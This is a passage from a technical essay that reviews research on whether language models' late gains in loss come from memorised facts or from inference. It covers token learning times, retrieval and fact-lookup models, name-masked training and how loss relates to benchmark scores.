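| "Albert Einstein was born in the month of ___" | Common word | A stored fact |
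| "Janelle ate some ice cream, because ___" | Common word | A grasp of whom the pronoun refers to |

Gains on both names and frequent words can therefore mix recall with inference. So can gains on numbers, because a model can remember the year of a battle but has to calculate the total of an unfamiliar bill. This weakens the reading-time studies as evidence for the detail view. They show that larger models are especially good at predicting names and rare words, and the nine-token test shows that some of this advantage comes from stored associations, but neither shows how much of the rest is copying and how much is inference.

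To tell whether a model infers the culprit's name from the clues or recalls it from training, researchers would have to change the text and see whether the prediction changes. If they swapped two suspects' alibis and the model's probability moved from one name to the other, the model would be using the clues. If the probability didn't move, the model's training data might have included the ending.

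## When individual tokens are learned during training

Researchers can also sort tokens by when a model learns to predict them, since word class doesn't separate tokens that need memory from tokens that need inference. If Gwern is right about the order of learning, the tokens that models learn last should be the ones that need inference.

### The same tokens at the same loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed individual tokens through the training of six OPT models, which had 125 million to 175 billion parameters and the same training data. They fitted a line to each token's perplexity from a chosen point in training onwards, and treated a downward slope as learning and an upward slope as forgetting. They treated a token as already learned if its perplexity began and ended within 5 percent of its average.

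Tokens that had levelled off early in the training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model were also flat in the larger models, while some that had levelled off in the largest model were still improving in the smaller ones. When Xia and colleagues plotted the curves against average loss instead of compute, the different sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training therefore makes much the same predictions as a large model early in training when their losses are equal. They concluded that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order.

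Their method gives less information about the order itself. A surname whose loss stays at 10 bits throughout training also has a flat curve, so "already learned" can include tokens that a model will never learn. The tokens with flat curves were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, so the label is probably right for most of them. But the loss on about 40 percent of all tokens fluctuated too much to fit any category, and the team found it hard to say what the tokens with rising loss had in common.

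A second experiment gives a better idea of what models learn late in training. Xia and colleagues generated text using only tokens to which their smallest model gave a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, as in "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". As training continued, the smallest model kept getting better at predicting such text, while larger ones improved at first and then got worse. Models therefore seem to learn grammar before plausibility, as on Gwern's ladder. But a sentence can be implausible because of unusual phrasing, factual errors or faulty logic, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these.

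Models of different sizes with the same perplexity also had about the same average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. On six of the tasks, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, or 3 bits per token, so reducing loss by one bit late in training improved accuracy more than the same reduction early on. But the team had picked those six because they improved abruptly, and accuracy rose gradually on 12 others.

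### Falling, rising and flat tokens in mathematical text

In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) further trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They sorted about 320,000 test tokens by whether the loss on each started and ended high or low. The loss stayed low for 51 percent of the tokens, fell for 26 percent, rose for 12 percent and stayed high for 11 percent.

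Most of the improvement therefore came from about a quarter of the tokens. The model had already learned a great deal, and one trained from scratch would have a far larger share of tokens whose loss falls. Lin and colleagues think the persistently high losses are probably due to inherent uncertainty in the text, but loss would also stay high on tokens that required a deduction too hard for TinyLlama.

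They then trained a reference model on a small collection of high-quality mathematical text and used it to choose the tokens that seemed most worth learning. A new model trained only on the 60 percent of tokens where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. It averaged 38 percent on nine sets of mainly mathematical questions, compared with 22 percent for a model trained on every token of the same text.

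This supports the idea that some bits matter much more than others. But the valuable tokens were the ones the model was ready to learn, which may not be the ones it would learn last. Some of the gain may also have come from steering the model towards the style of the reference collection, which included material generated by GPT models.

### A step for each token

Wang tried to determine when a model learns each token, using more than 110 training runs. The longest run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics, reasoning and code. Another 50 runs trained a 290-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, from 1 to 35 billion tokens. A further 60 runs trained models of different sizes, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each.

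The loss on a token typically stayed high for a while, fell within a fairly short period and then levelled off. Wang fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

loss(t) ≈ e + h × [1 − σ(k(t − c))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here t is the training step. The loss starts near e + h and ends near e, so the height h is the size of the drop. The centre c, which Wang calls the token's learning time, is the step at which half of the drop has happened. The sharpness k determines how sudden the drop is.

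Suppose a token's loss falls from 4 nats to 1, with its centre at step 100,000 and a sharpness of 0.44 per thousand steps. The loss is 3.7 nats at step 95,000, 2.5 at step 100,000 and 1.3 at step 105,000. Four-fifths of the drop happens within those 10,000 steps, and the token contributes little to the model's improvement before or after them. With half the sharpness, the same part of the drop would take 20,000 steps.

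Learning times are fairly reproducible. When Wang repeated the training with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same point each time. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) had found something similar by comparing the learning curves of a million tokens across five runs of a model with 124 million parameters. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of the other tokens' curves. The order in which a model learns tokens therefore depends much more on the text than on chance.

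### From learning times to the loss curve

The slope of a sigmoid is a single pulse, which peaks at the centre and has a total area equal to the height. The rate at which the average loss falls is the average of all the tokens' pulses. Wang shifted the pulses so that their centres coincided, and found that tokens learned early and tokens learned late had pulses of much the same average shape. If g is this shared pulse and p(c) is the density of tokens with their centre at c, then

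rate of fall at step t ≈ ∫ p(c) g(t − c) dc

The loss falls fastest when the most tokens are near their centres. Suppose the loss on each of a million test tokens drops by 0.8 nats when the model learns that token. If 5,000 tokens have their centres in a given stretch of 1,000 steps, the average loss falls by about 0.004 nats over that stretch. If only 500 do in a later stretch of the same length, it falls by about 0.0004 nats.

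Many tokens had early centres, and the number with later centres fell roughly as a power law. Combining this distribution with the shared pulse closely reproduced the measured slope of the loss curve. The same method worked when Wang replaced training steps with the amount of text or the size of the model. It also worked on a much smaller model with different text mixtures and tokenizers.

Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because the average of the fits must match the average loss if every token's curve fits well. But the match also holds when one shared pulse replaces all the individual ones. This means that the loss curve flattens mainly because fewer tokens reach their drop in each stretch of training, and hardly at all because late drops are smaller or slower. Michaud and colleagues had assumed something like this in their theory of skills learned one by one, but could demonstrate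 it only on artificial tasks.

### Noisy tokens in OLMo-2

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026) finds less orderly token losses in OLMo-2 models trained on different amounts of text. The curves varied widely, were often noisy and had no obvious common shape. Power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them, whereas Wang argues that losses on individual tokens do not follow power laws. The loss followed a clean power law only when averaged over many tokens.

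The two results conflict less than they seem to. The similar pulses Wang reports are averages over large groups of tokens, and erratic curves can have a smooth average. Wang also says that the sigmoid is only a simple way to find the main drop in a noisy curve, and allows the sigmoid to rise as well as fall.

The choice of horizontal axis may also matter. If a token's loss follows a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, the part of the drop still to come is

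h / (1 + (t/c)^k)

Long after the centre, this is close to the power law h × (c/t)^k, so a gradual step and a power law can be hard to tell apart, especially with few measurements and a lot of noise.

Much of the noise probably comes from competition between tokens. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and measured how much deterioration on some tokens cancelled improvements on others. Their measure of this interference is 1 minus the ratio of the net change in loss to the sum of the absolute changes on individual tokens. It rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 around the point early in training where the loss curve abruptly flattened.

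At 0.95, if the absolute changes in loss across all tokens add up to 100 nats, 52.5 are decreases and 47.5 are increases, for a net decrease of 5. The average loss can fall smoothly while the loss on most individual tokens goes up and down. Some of the increases may not be mistakes, because a better predictor can have a higher loss on a single token, as in the tea example.

The learning time of any one token is therefore unreliable, but averages over thousands of tokens can still reveal an order.

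### Which tokens come late

In Wang's main run, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web text earliest on average. Mathematics and texts about general knowledge came next, and reasoning, question-answering and code came last. The sizes and sharpness of the drops differed much less. This table gives the median for each kind of text, divided by the median for all tokens:

| Kind of text | When the model learned it | Size of drop | Sharpness |
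|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | Early | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Mathematics | Middle | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Knowledge, English | Middle | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Knowledge, Chinese | Middle | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning | Late | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Question-answering, English | Late | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Code | Latest | 1.05 | 1.14 |

The model learned rare tokens later than common ones. It also learned tokens later if they depended on distant text. Wang measured this dependence by finding the shortest context that gave 90 percent of the model's full performance on a token. The average learning time rose steadily with the length of this context, up to and beyond 256 tokens.

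This is the best evidence so far that models learn in roughly the order Gwern described, but it does not show that inference makes up most of the remaining loss. For example, if a test set has 600 tokens from web pages and 50 from reasoning texts, and a model learns 10 percent of the web tokens and 30 percent of the reasoning tokens late, then it learns 60 web tokens and 15 reasoning tokens late. Since the drops in loss are about the same size, the web pages account for four times as much of the late improvement, even though reasoning tokens are three times as likely to be learned late.

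The labels also apply to whole documents, which mix different kinds of tokens. A program contains brackets that follow from the language's grammar, variable names that a model can copy, and library functions that the model has to remember. Only some of its tokens require working out what the program does. Question-answering texts can include questions that only require recall, such as the capital of Mongolia. A reasoning text contains numbers repeated from the problem and many ordinary connecting words.

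Code might be learned late because the model saw less of it. Wang suggests that Chinese tokens were learned slightly later than English ones partly because of the balance of languages in the training text, and the balance between web pages and code could have a similar effect.

### Rare tokens and difficult tokens

Rarity is the main obstacle to reading these results as evidence for the last-bits claim. The detail view also predicts that rare tokens come late, because models need many examples to learn rare facts. In Wang's explanation for the power law, language consists of patterns at different levels of complexity. Each higher level has many more patterns, but each one is used less often. A model can predict a token only once it has learned every pattern the token depends on. The most complex patterns are also the rarest, so either rarity or complexity could explain why a token is learned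 late.

Chang and colleagues tried to separate statistically the influences on when their models learned a token. A token's frequency in the training data explained 76 percent of the variation. Adding the length of the available context explained only another 0.1 percent, and part of speech another 1.4 percent. Difficulty therefore seems to explain little of when a token is learned.

But their definition of learning favors frequent tokens. They counted a token as learned once its loss was halfway between chance and the best value the model reached. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits. Suppose a word makes up 1 percent of all text and the model's loss on it eventually falls to 3 bits. The halfway point is 9.3 bits, but a model that ignores context and always gives the word a 1 percent probability already has a loss of 6.6 bits. The word would therefore count as learned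 before the model had learned anything about when people use it.

The small effect of context is also weaker evidence than it seems. Chang and colleagues measured how much text came before a token, whereas Wang measured how much of that text the model needed to predict the token. A token can have a hundred tokens before it and depend only on the last two. Chang and colleagues also used contexts of at most 128 tokens, which are too short to include most of the distant clues in a story.

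Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that models learn to use nearby text first and more distant text later in training. In their models, the loss on a token also fell as a power law with its position in a context of 1,024 tokens, since later tokens have more text before them. Larger models did better at every position except the first, which has no text before it. They also improved faster than smaller ones at early positions, so size helped them get more from a short context as well as use a longer one. These results don't show whether the models used the context to make inferences or to copy from it.

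### Longer expressions at equal frequency

Wang also ran an experiment that separates difficulty from frequency more directly. The model had to work out expressions with additions, subtractions and multiplications, using arithmetic that wraps around at 23, as a clock does at 12. The expressions had ten lengths, each making up a tenth of the 51.2 million training examples. Only the answer counted towards the loss. There are 23 possible answers, so a model that guesses has a loss of about 3.1 nats, and one that calculates correctly has a loss of zero.

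The model learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, although all lengths were equally common. The average loss fell in nearly a straight line and did not follow the power law seen in real text. When Wang made the longer expressions rarer, the model again learned the expressions from shortest to longest.

The result shows that difficulty alone can delay learning. It is the clearest support for Gwern's view of the order in which models learn. However, although each length appeared equally often, individual expressions did not. If the shortest expressions consist of two numbers and one operation, only 1,587 of them exist, so the model would see each one thousands of times and could memorize them all. Longer expressions are so numerous that they would rarely repeat, so the model would have to learn a procedure. This resembles Gwern's argument that models memorize sums before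 they learn to add.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* describes a similar order in ordinary language models. It tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks simple enough for fairly small models to learn. The models learned to copy first, then to change the form of words, extract facts from a passage and work out simple references. Logical operations and simple world knowledge came later, followed by multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. The study ranked the tasks for each model by when it first reached 80 percent accuracy, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81.

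In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a task that combines two simpler ones after learning both of them. In 19 cases they learned the combination before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. Agreement between models also depends on how learning is defined. It dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, which a weak model can reach early without being able to do the task.

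This evidence supports the claim that models learn multi-step reasoning later in training, but not that they learn all inference later. They learn to resolve simple references, like the one in Gwern's sentence about Janelle, early on, and they learn some logical operations before knowledge of the world.

### Tokens that models never learn

A token that the model never learns has no learning time, so ordering tokens by learning time leaves it out, even though the last-bits claim is about what models have yet to learn.

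Tokens that the model never learns can also distort the apparent order of learning. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that seemed to be among the earliest learned, even though they were very unlikely given the few words before them. On 96 percent of these, the loss never fell more than 5 percent below chance. The loss reached its lowest point early, while the model was still learning which words are common, and the method counted that small dip as learning. A study that mixes such tokens with properly learned ones will date some of the hardest tokens too early.

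The arithmetic experiment shows why a persistently high loss is not evidence that a token is unguessable. After 400,000 steps, Wang's model still had not learned some of the expressions, although each has exactly one right answer. Wang went back to three earlier points in training and continued from each for 10,000 steps, replacing 5 percent of the examples with unlearned expressions that had random wrong answers. This barely affected the model's progress. At that stage, the model learned no more from the unlearned expressions than from noise, even though all the loss on them was reducible.

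The loss on the murderer's name in a detective story could likewise stay flat until a model is large enough, or has trained long enough, to use the clues.

How soon a model learns a token depends partly on the training text. In the arithmetic experiment, Wang moved a tenth of the training examples from expressions the model had learned early to expressions it was about to learn. The model then reached a given loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain late in training. More of the individual drops in loss came earlier, but they did not become larger or sharper. In real text, where Wang could choose only whole passages, not single tokens, a similar change made the loss fall just 11 percent faster.

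## Moving facts out of the model's weights

Another way to separate recall from inference is to change where a model gets its facts. Researchers have given small models a store of facts to consult and have trained models on text with the names removed.

Suppose a large model's loss is 0.2 nats per token lower than a small model's. If the large model gained all of that by storing more facts, the small model should match its loss once it can look the facts up in a database, but should still do worse on problems that need inference. If the gain came from better inference, the database would hardly help. A database can supply "Ulaanbaatar" after "The capital of Mongolia is", but not the murderer in a novel that nobody has written about. The test therefore needs to measure both the loss and performance on tasks whose answers are not in the database.

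### RETRO and its database

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021) introduced RETRO, a DeepMind model that searches a text database as it predicts. RETRO handles text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it finds the most similar passages in the database and uses them, along with the text that followed them, to predict the next chunk. In testing, the database held 1.75 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla was trained on.

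The team trained versions with 172 million to 7.5 billion parameters on roughly 400 billion tokens. At every size, retrieval lowered the loss by about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. The largest version had a lower loss than Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on most of the Pile's test sets.

Retrieval didn't help with mathematics problems, which makes sense if a model has to work out the answers. But it didn't help with chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system either, and those take no unusual reasoning. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the search had found nothing useful for either. With further training and retrieved documents, the largest RETRO model answered 45.5 percent of a set of factual questions, compared with 30.4 percent for a similar model without documents. The team didn't run a comparable test of reasoning, so the RETRO results address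 only the half of the argument about facts.

Copying also accounts for a good deal of RETRO's reduction in loss. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the loss was 3.13 nats per token without retrieval, 2.94 with a database of 4 billion tokens from Wikipedia, and 1.37 with the full database. The last figure is below Hoffmann and colleagues' estimated floor for natural text, partly because the database contained pieces of the test articles that the RETRO team's filters had missed.

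Borgeaud and colleagues checked for this and still found a gain on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text, so they concluded that RETRO did more than copy. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) challenged this conclusion by looking at individual tokens. Retrieval cut the loss by 11 percent overall, and the pattern of gains suggested that RETRO enters a "copy mode" when the tokens just before the next one match a retrieved passage. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) found that the gain on a chunk depended more on how many tokens it shared with the retrieved passage than on how similar they were in meaning.

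The tenfold figure therefore overstates what facts contribute, because a model that copies a sentence saves bits on its commas and connecting words as well as on its names and dates.

### Looking facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, supplied single facts instead of passages. They later renamed their models limited-memory language models. In the training sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", they inserted a query for his birth date and the database's answer just before the date. The model learns to write the query and copy the answer into the sentence. The database's answer itself doesn't count towards the loss, so training does little to make the model memorize the date.

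The team trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters on eight passes through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a database of 54.6 million facts. Lookups reduced perplexity by an average of 1.98 points. In short biographies written by the largest model, lookups raised the share of statements supported by a trusted source from 14.0 to 31.9 percent. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0 percent. The lookup model's score fell to 12.8 percent without the database, so it had not also memorized the facts.

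On five tests of common sense and elementary science, the same model averaged 37.8 percent and its ordinary counterpart averaged 37.7 percent. Lookups made the model nearly as accurate about facts as one 18 times its size, without changing its general understanding. But guessing would score 30.7 percent, so neither model showed much understanding.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended the method to any short factual phrase, and let the model search with its internal state instead of a written query. They trained models of two sizes on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured perplexity on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, whose facts the database mostly covered:

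| Model | Perplexity | Trivia questions | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M parameters | 14.4 | 6.4% | 38.4% |
| 135M with lookups | 11.8 | 28.4% | 38.5% |
| 360M parameters | 14.0 | 7.5% | 41.8% |
| 360M with lookups | 10.5 | 31.4% | 40.6% |

The second and third rows match the prediction closely. With lookups, the small model has a much lower loss than the larger one and answers almost four times as many trivia questions, but its general score stays the same. Lookups lowered the small model's loss by 0.20 nats per token, whereas nearly tripling the number of parameters lowered it by only 0.03.

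These savings are somewhat overstated, because both teams told the model where each lookup belonged when they measured perplexity, and knowing that a fact comes next is itself information about the text. Feldman and colleagues also calculated a pessimistic version of perplexity that includes the loss from predicting where lookups occur, and the models ranked in the same order.

For the 360-million-parameter model, lookups reduced the total loss by about 11 percent, from 2.64 to 2.35 nats. The share of the reducible loss that is due to facts is unknown, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text. The test used encyclopedia articles, which contain far more facts than a novel does.

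Lookups didn't raise the general scores, as they should have if storing facts uses up room that a model could otherwise use for reasoning. A better test, using 360-million-parameter models trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave the same result. Both models' general scores were well above chance, at 55.1 percent with lookups and 55.0 percent without, while lookups nearly doubled the score on trivia questions, from 18.6 to 36.9 percent.

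### Memory banks for rare knowledge

A store of facts can also consist of parameters. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into nested groups by topic and gave each group its own block of parameters. Their models always use a core set of parameters and add only the blocks that match the current text. Every document can train the core, but only documents on similar topics train a given block. One model had a core of 160 million parameters and 4.6 billion more in blocks, of which it used 18 million at a time.

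Extra parameters and extra training could lower the loss by themselves. As a control, the team also trained a general block of the same size for use with any text. The models below all trained on a total of 2.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Wikipedia perplexity | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M core, general block | 16.7 | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| 160M core, matching blocks | 14.2 | 40.3% | 48.7% |
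| 410M, no memory | 13.8 | 41.1% | 53.2% |

The specific-knowledge tests include trivia and school science questions. Most of the common-knowledge tests involve finding answers in a supplied passage or working out whom a pronoun refers to, so they come closer to measuring inference.

The larger model's loss is 0.19 nats per token lower than the small core's with the general block. Switching to the matching blocks closes 0.16 nats of that gap, or about 85 percent. It also closes 85 percent of the gap in specific knowledge, but only 15 percent of the gap in common knowledge. This suggests that on encyclopedia text, most of the larger model's improvement in loss came from knowledge tied to particular topics, but that this knowledge doesn't explain most of its advantage at reading and following references.

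The proportions are less extreme at the next size up. Matching blocks closed about 44 percent of the loss gap between a 410-million-parameter core and a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They closed 52 percent of the gap in specific knowledge and 11 percent in common knowledge. This comparison is rougher because the largest model trained on half as much text.

Another experiment compared models with about the same number of parameters in use. Pouransari and colleagues froze the 160-million-parameter core and added 238 million parameters of memory matched to the topic. Compared with an ordinary model of about 410 million parameters, all of which take part in every prediction, the combination scored higher on specific knowledge (44.6 against 40.9 percent) but lower on common knowledge (49.2 against 52.3 percent).

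The 85 percent figure has a small bias because the team used the whole of each Wikipedia article to choose its blocks, which gives the model information about text it has yet to predict. With 4,096 groups at the finest level, the choice provides at most 12 bits per article. An average article has about 600 tokens, so that is at most 0.014 nats per token, less than a tenth of the gain.

A larger uncertainty is what the blocks contain. A block trained on football articles can learn match results, but it can also learn how reporters describe a goal. The figure therefore measures all topic-specific knowledge, including vocabulary and phrasing, and the share due to facts alone could be much lower.

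The blocks clearly store some rare facts. For the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when it had memory blocks. Pouransari and colleagues attribute the improvement to less forgetting, because documents on unrelated topics can't overwrite a block. Huang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why small networks fail to learn rare tasks. If they are right, part of the benefit of size is protection from interference, which a separate store can provide more efficiently.

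One result suggests that moving facts out helps with other skills. The 410-million-parameter core with a general block scored 55.5 percent on common knowledge, while an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 53.2 percent. The team thinks the bank helped by storing rare facts so the core didn't have to, but calls the evidence preliminary. The general block also gave the core 50 million extra parameters. Feldman and colleagues saw no such benefit.

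### Replacing names with placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) removed facts from the training text without giving the model a separate store to look them up in. Software replaced the names of people, places, companies and other entities with labels, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in". Each label stayed the same throughout a document, so the model could follow who did what. Numbers and dates stayed in the text, and the software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names.

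The team trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the altered text, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and 2.5 billion to 20 billion tokens. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens:

| Measure | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (per token) | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| Factual statements completed without documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |
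| Natural Questions, with retrieved documents | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with retrieved documents | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| Physical common sense | 73.7% | 79.2% |

The knowledgeless model has a much higher loss and can recall almost no facts, yet it answers questions better than an ordinary model when both are given the documents. A model with lower loss is therefore not always more useful. An ordinary model lowers its loss by memorizing facts such as where Obama was born, but this doesn't help it read a document about someone else, and it may lead the model to answer from memory when the document disagrees.

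Cohen and colleagues tested whether any damage to the training text would have the same effect. Random masking, hiding whole stretches of text and swapping names for other names each raised the Natural Questions score only slightly, to between 36.9 and 38.1. The researchers also varied how many of the names found by the software they replaced. As the share rose from none to half, three-quarters and all, accuracy without documents fell from 34.1 percent to 20.9, 9.0 and 2.9 percent, while the average on three commonsense tests rose from 55.6 to 55.9, 58.4 and 60.8. This steady trend makes it less likely that the gain is an accident of one training run.

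It is harder to tell whether the knowledgeless models reason better. At test time they also received labels showing whether a name belongs to a person or a place, which makes a "who" question easier to answer. When the team put the real names back, the score on a fact-checking test fell from 93.8 to 89.6, still higher than any ordinary model's score. All the models also had further training on examples from each test, so the scores partly measure how quickly a model picks up the format. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues gave their models such training, and neither group saw a consistent gain on CommonsenseQA or physical common sense.

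The difference in loss, 1.31 nats per token, is not a clean measure of how much names and facts contribute, because the two models were predicting different texts. Cohen and colleagues describe using 100 random identifiers for the labels. If each new entity gets one at random, its first appearance adds about 6.6 bits of loss that no model can avoid, whereas a famous name would often have been easier to predict. After that, copying a label may be easier than copying a long name, so the change can also lower the loss on some tokens. The team also trained a separate tokenizer for each version of the text, which makes losses per token harder to compare.

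The numbers are also suspicious. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.9 nats per token after training on 140 times as much text, so 0.95 is far too low for ordinary text. The gap of 1.31 nats is also more than four times the reduction Feldman and colleagues got by supplying a 360-million-parameter model with facts. A fairer comparison would measure loss only on the words that appear in both versions. Even then, the placeholders would remove clues from the preceding text, so some of the difference would not come from missing knowledge.

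## Models with equal loss and unequal reasoning

Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless model had a higher loss than its ordinary counterpart but answered questions better. However, the two models predicted different texts. A cleaner test compares models that predict the same text equally well. If loss determined how well a model reasons, these models would also reason equally well. Studies of many models suggest that they reason almost equally well, but experiments that change a model's design show that their reasoning can still differ.

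### Benchmark scores and bits per character

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models from a range of developers. They measured each model's loss, in bits per character, on web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters or more of each. All the text dated from mid to late 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Every model had the same 1,900 tokens of context.

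They then compared these losses with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as loss falls. The correlation was −0.93 for the overall averages and between −0.94 and −0.95 within each of the three areas. Scores typically fell about three points from the line, and rewording a prompt can change a score by that much.

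These correlations pair each ability with text on the same subject. Huang and colleagues found that the relationship was much weaker when the subjects differed, and their published figures show by how much. Across 16 general-purpose models, the average mathematics score has a correlation of −0.97 with loss on mathematics papers but only −0.79 with loss on web pages. Loss on the papers accounts for about 93 percent of the variation in mathematics scores, and loss on web pages for about 63 percent. Four of the models show what this means in practice:

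| Model | Loss on web pages (bits per character) | Loss on mathematics papers (bits per character) | Knowledge and common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 30B | 0.577 | 0.456 | 59.1% | 30.0% |
| Yi, 34B | 0.572 | 0.421 | 61.8% | 45.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.559 | 0.394 | 63.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.527 | 0.429 | 63.1% | 40.4% |

Llama 1 and Yi are similar in size, predict web pages almost equally well and have similar knowledge scores, but Yi's mathematics score is one and a half times Llama 1's. Llama 2 predicts web pages best of the four models but ranks third in mathematics. The last-bits claim is about loss on ordinary text, most of which contains no mathematics, so the weaker correlation is more relevant.

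Even when loss is measured on mathematical text, models with nearly equal loss can score very differently on mathematics problems. Llemma 7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, and the general-purpose DeepSeek 67B have nearly the same loss on mathematics papers, 0.431 and 0.430 bits per character. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llemma scores 31.7 percent and DeepSeek 56.0 percent. The two are much closer on competition problems (14.9 and 16.6 percent) and on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam (52.7 and 54.1 percent). Predicting research papers and solving word problems evidently each require some skills that the other doesn't.

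The 16 models exclude three from Alibaba's Qwen family, which Huang and colleagues also left out of their mathematics correlations. They found that the Qwen models predicted even the least predictable fifth of the tokens in each benchmark problem unusually well, which suggests that the problems were in the training data. The models' benchmark scores were also higher than their loss on mathematics papers would predict. A model trained on a problem and its answer can reproduce the answer, so a high score on a reasoning benchmark isn't always evidence of reasoning.

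The straight line may not hold for code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that earlier work treated code as a branch of natural language and overlooked its strict syntax and formally defined abstractions. In Huang and colleagues' results, the DeepSeek-Coder models consistently score above the line. The version with 6.7 billion parameters averages 46.6 percent on the coding tests, compared with 35.1 percent for Jamba, a much larger general-purpose model with a lower loss on the same code. Huang's team suspected that DeepSeek had trained its models on material resembling the tests, but couldn't check.

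### Whether later bits are worth more

The straight-line relationship between loss and score is hard to reconcile with Gwern's view that the final bits are the most valuable, because it means that every bit is worth the same. Between Falcon 7B, the weakest model at mathematics, and Mixtral, the strongest outside the Qwen family and the specialized models, loss on mathematics papers falls by 0.147 bits per character and the average score rises by 31.6 points. This is about two points for each hundredth of a bit, so small reductions in loss matter a great deal, but they don't matter more when loss is already low than when it is high.

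*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports a curve that fits Gwern's view better. The team trained 47 models of the same basic design, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Each model's score was its average over a large set of tests, after subtracting the score expected from guessing. Score and loss were closely related, and as the loss fell, smaller reductions brought larger gains in the score.

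The limits of test scores offer a more mundane explanation for the curve, however. Sardana and colleagues note that their smaller models did little better than guessing on many of the tests. A model can reduce its loss considerably while its score on a hard test stays at chance, and later reductions then seem more valuable because they are the first to raise the score. Scores also can't exceed 100 percent. The larger models in Huang and colleagues' study scored above 80 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and were becoming harder to tell apart.

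The two studies may therefore show different parts of the same S-shaped curve. Small models are on the lower bend, where the slope is increasing, and Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models that were past it. If so, the rising value of each bit depends partly on the test, because a harder test would have its steep section at a lower loss.

It is also unclear how close any of these models came to the last bits, because the estimated loss floor depends on the runs used to fit it. Sardana and colleagues fitted the standard scaling formula to their own runs and got a floor of 0.17 nats per token using only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, but 1.45 using all of them.

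### Images close to the floor

The irreducible loss is unknown for text but much clearer for very small images. Henighan and colleagues shrank photographs to 8 by 8 pixels and trained models to predict the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn, for a total of 192 values per image. They estimated the irreducible loss at 602 nats per image. By their formula, a model with a billion parameters has a reducible loss of only about 4 nats per image, so it is close to a perfect model of these images.

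The image models that kept getting better at classification after their generative loss had nearly flattened used larger images (32 by 32 pixels). Their loss looked flat mainly because most of it was irreducible, about 6,800 nats per image. According to the formula, going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers the total loss by only about 3 percent, but it lowers the reducible loss by 38 percent, from about 650 nats per image to about 400.

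The classifiers therefore improved while the models were still learning a good deal and had hundreds of nats left to learn. The experiment shows that useful learning can continue while the loss curve looks nearly flat, which matters for text too. It doesn't show that ability is concentrated in the last few nats, because no model of these larger images got that close.

In the same work, only a small part of an image's loss concerns what the image depicts. The images belonged to 1,000 categories, and specifying a category takes at most 6.9 nats, so perfect knowledge of the category could lower the loss on an average image by no more than that, about a thousandth of the total. When Henighan and colleagues gave a model an image's caption, the loss on the image fell by only about 8 nats, although many captions had little to do with their images.

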